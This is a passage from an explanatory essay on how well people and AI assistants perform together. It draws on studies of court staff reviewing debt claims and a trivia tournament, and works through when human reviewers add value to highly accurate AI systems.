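Students with the assistant were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate than unaided students and took 25.9% less time. They also did better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but their average lead was only about one point and not statistically significant. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

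The last row of the table may be the most useful result, even though accuracy barely changed. Students with the assistant caught 17 of the 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for too much, compared with 11 of 18 for students without it, but they also raised slightly more false alarms. For a defendant who isn't there to object, catching those six additional cases probably matters more than the one-point change in accuracy.

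This is some of the best evidence that people and an AI can work well together on realistic tasks, and it fits the idea that evidence should be quick to check. It doesn't show that the quotations made the difference, because no group saw the recommendations without them. The students also had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, which court staff don't have. Worledge and colleagues expect the lack of time to make the assistant more valuable in a real court, but it might equally lead staff to stop opening the quotations. In the trivia tournament, players tended to trust explanations that contained quotes, although quotes did not predict whether the AI was right. But explanations that cited specific clues in the question made players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

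### Leaving some decisions to the AI

If people with AI do worse than the AI alone, the simplest remedy is to let the AI decide, either in all cases or only in those it handles well. Someone then has to judge the AI's record in advance instead of each answer.

The trivia tournament tested both kinds of judgement in the same people. In one type of round, the AI could answer for its team without consulting anyone, and a team that didn't trust it could mute it for the rest of the game. In one match, an AI interrupted to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the right answer was Christ, and its team muted it at once. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting the AI than they would have by leaving it on. Those eight got 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. People can evidently learn a good deal about when to let an AI answer for them, at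 least when they see each result immediately.

The players also judged individual suggestions fairly well. They wrote down their own answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. They failed to take up a right suggestion in 3.9% of cases and dropped a right answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7%. In 5.5% they reached a right answer that neither they nor the AI had started with, which no method of choosing between existing answers could do. Agreement led them astray. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team missed the right answer 64.5% of the time. The question writers had tried to make the questions hard for people and AI in different ways, so other tasks may leave less room for this kind of teamwork.

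Vaccaro and colleagues give an important reason not to hand over decisions on the strength of average accuracy. Some errors are rare and very expensive, and a person may be worth keeping for those alone. Suppose that in 1,000 cases an AI makes 40 errors, four of them severe, while a person with the AI makes 60, one of them severe. If a severe error costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary one, the costs are

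$$36+4k \quad\text{for the AI alone},\qquad 59+k \quad\text{for the person with the AI}$$

The person is worth keeping if $k$ is greater than about 7.7. These numbers are invented, and the argument works only if people catch the severe errors, because an accountable person who approves nearly everything adds cost and delay but no protection. Few of the pooled experiments measured whether people catch such errors.

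### Complementary performance when the AI is nearly always right

As AI systems improve, people will outperform them on fewer tasks, and the results from 2024 suggest that complementary performance will then become rarer. Part of the reason is that a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors for people to correct. If a person reviews every recommendation on a yes-or-no task and catches half of the AI's errors, she beats the AI only if she overturns fewer right recommendations than wrong ones.

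| AI accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors the person corrects | Right recommendations she must stay below overturning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 100 of 800 (12.5%) |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 25 of 950 (2.6%) |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 5 of 990 (0.5%) |

If an AI is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who catches half of its mistakes will still lower overall accuracy if she overturns more than one in 200 of its correct recommendations. In the experiment on house prices, people who saw the AI's recommendations were wrong about roughly 18% of the houses it got right. A person who reviews every case therefore has to be extremely good at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones to help. She has a much better chance if she reviews only the cases most likely to contain an error, but someone has to identify those cases. Xu and colleagues regard identifying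 them as the main obstacle, more than people's accuracy on the tasks themselves.

People can add something when they have information or skills the AI lacks, even long after its average accuracy has passed theirs. On the deception questions, participants noticed attempts at manipulation that the AI missed, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats. In one of these datasets, people did slightly better than the AI overall, 83.3% against 81.7%. In other settings, a doctor can examine the patient, and a judge may know that a particular debt buyer's records are often wrong.

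The AI that scores best alone is not necessarily much better to work with. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) compares a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the far stronger GPT-4o. The smaller model raised people's performance by an average of 16 percentage points and the larger one by 24, a much smaller difference than the one between the models' scores when working alone. People with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone. The paper attributes this to people who asked for what they needed, checked for errors and relied on the AI appropriately. A hospital choosing between two systems would learn more from testing them with its own doctors than from comparing their benchmark scores.

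The AI alone is the right standard when using it alone is a real option. Hotel reviews can be sorted by AI alone, so if a person working with the AI does worse than the AI would, the person's time is wasted. Where the law requires a judge to decide, the practical choice is which tool, if any, the judge should use. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that the gain over people alone is a reasonable measure in such cases. Comparison with the AI alone still shows how much accuracy is lost by requiring a judge to decide, which the public may want to know before deciding whether to keep the requirement.
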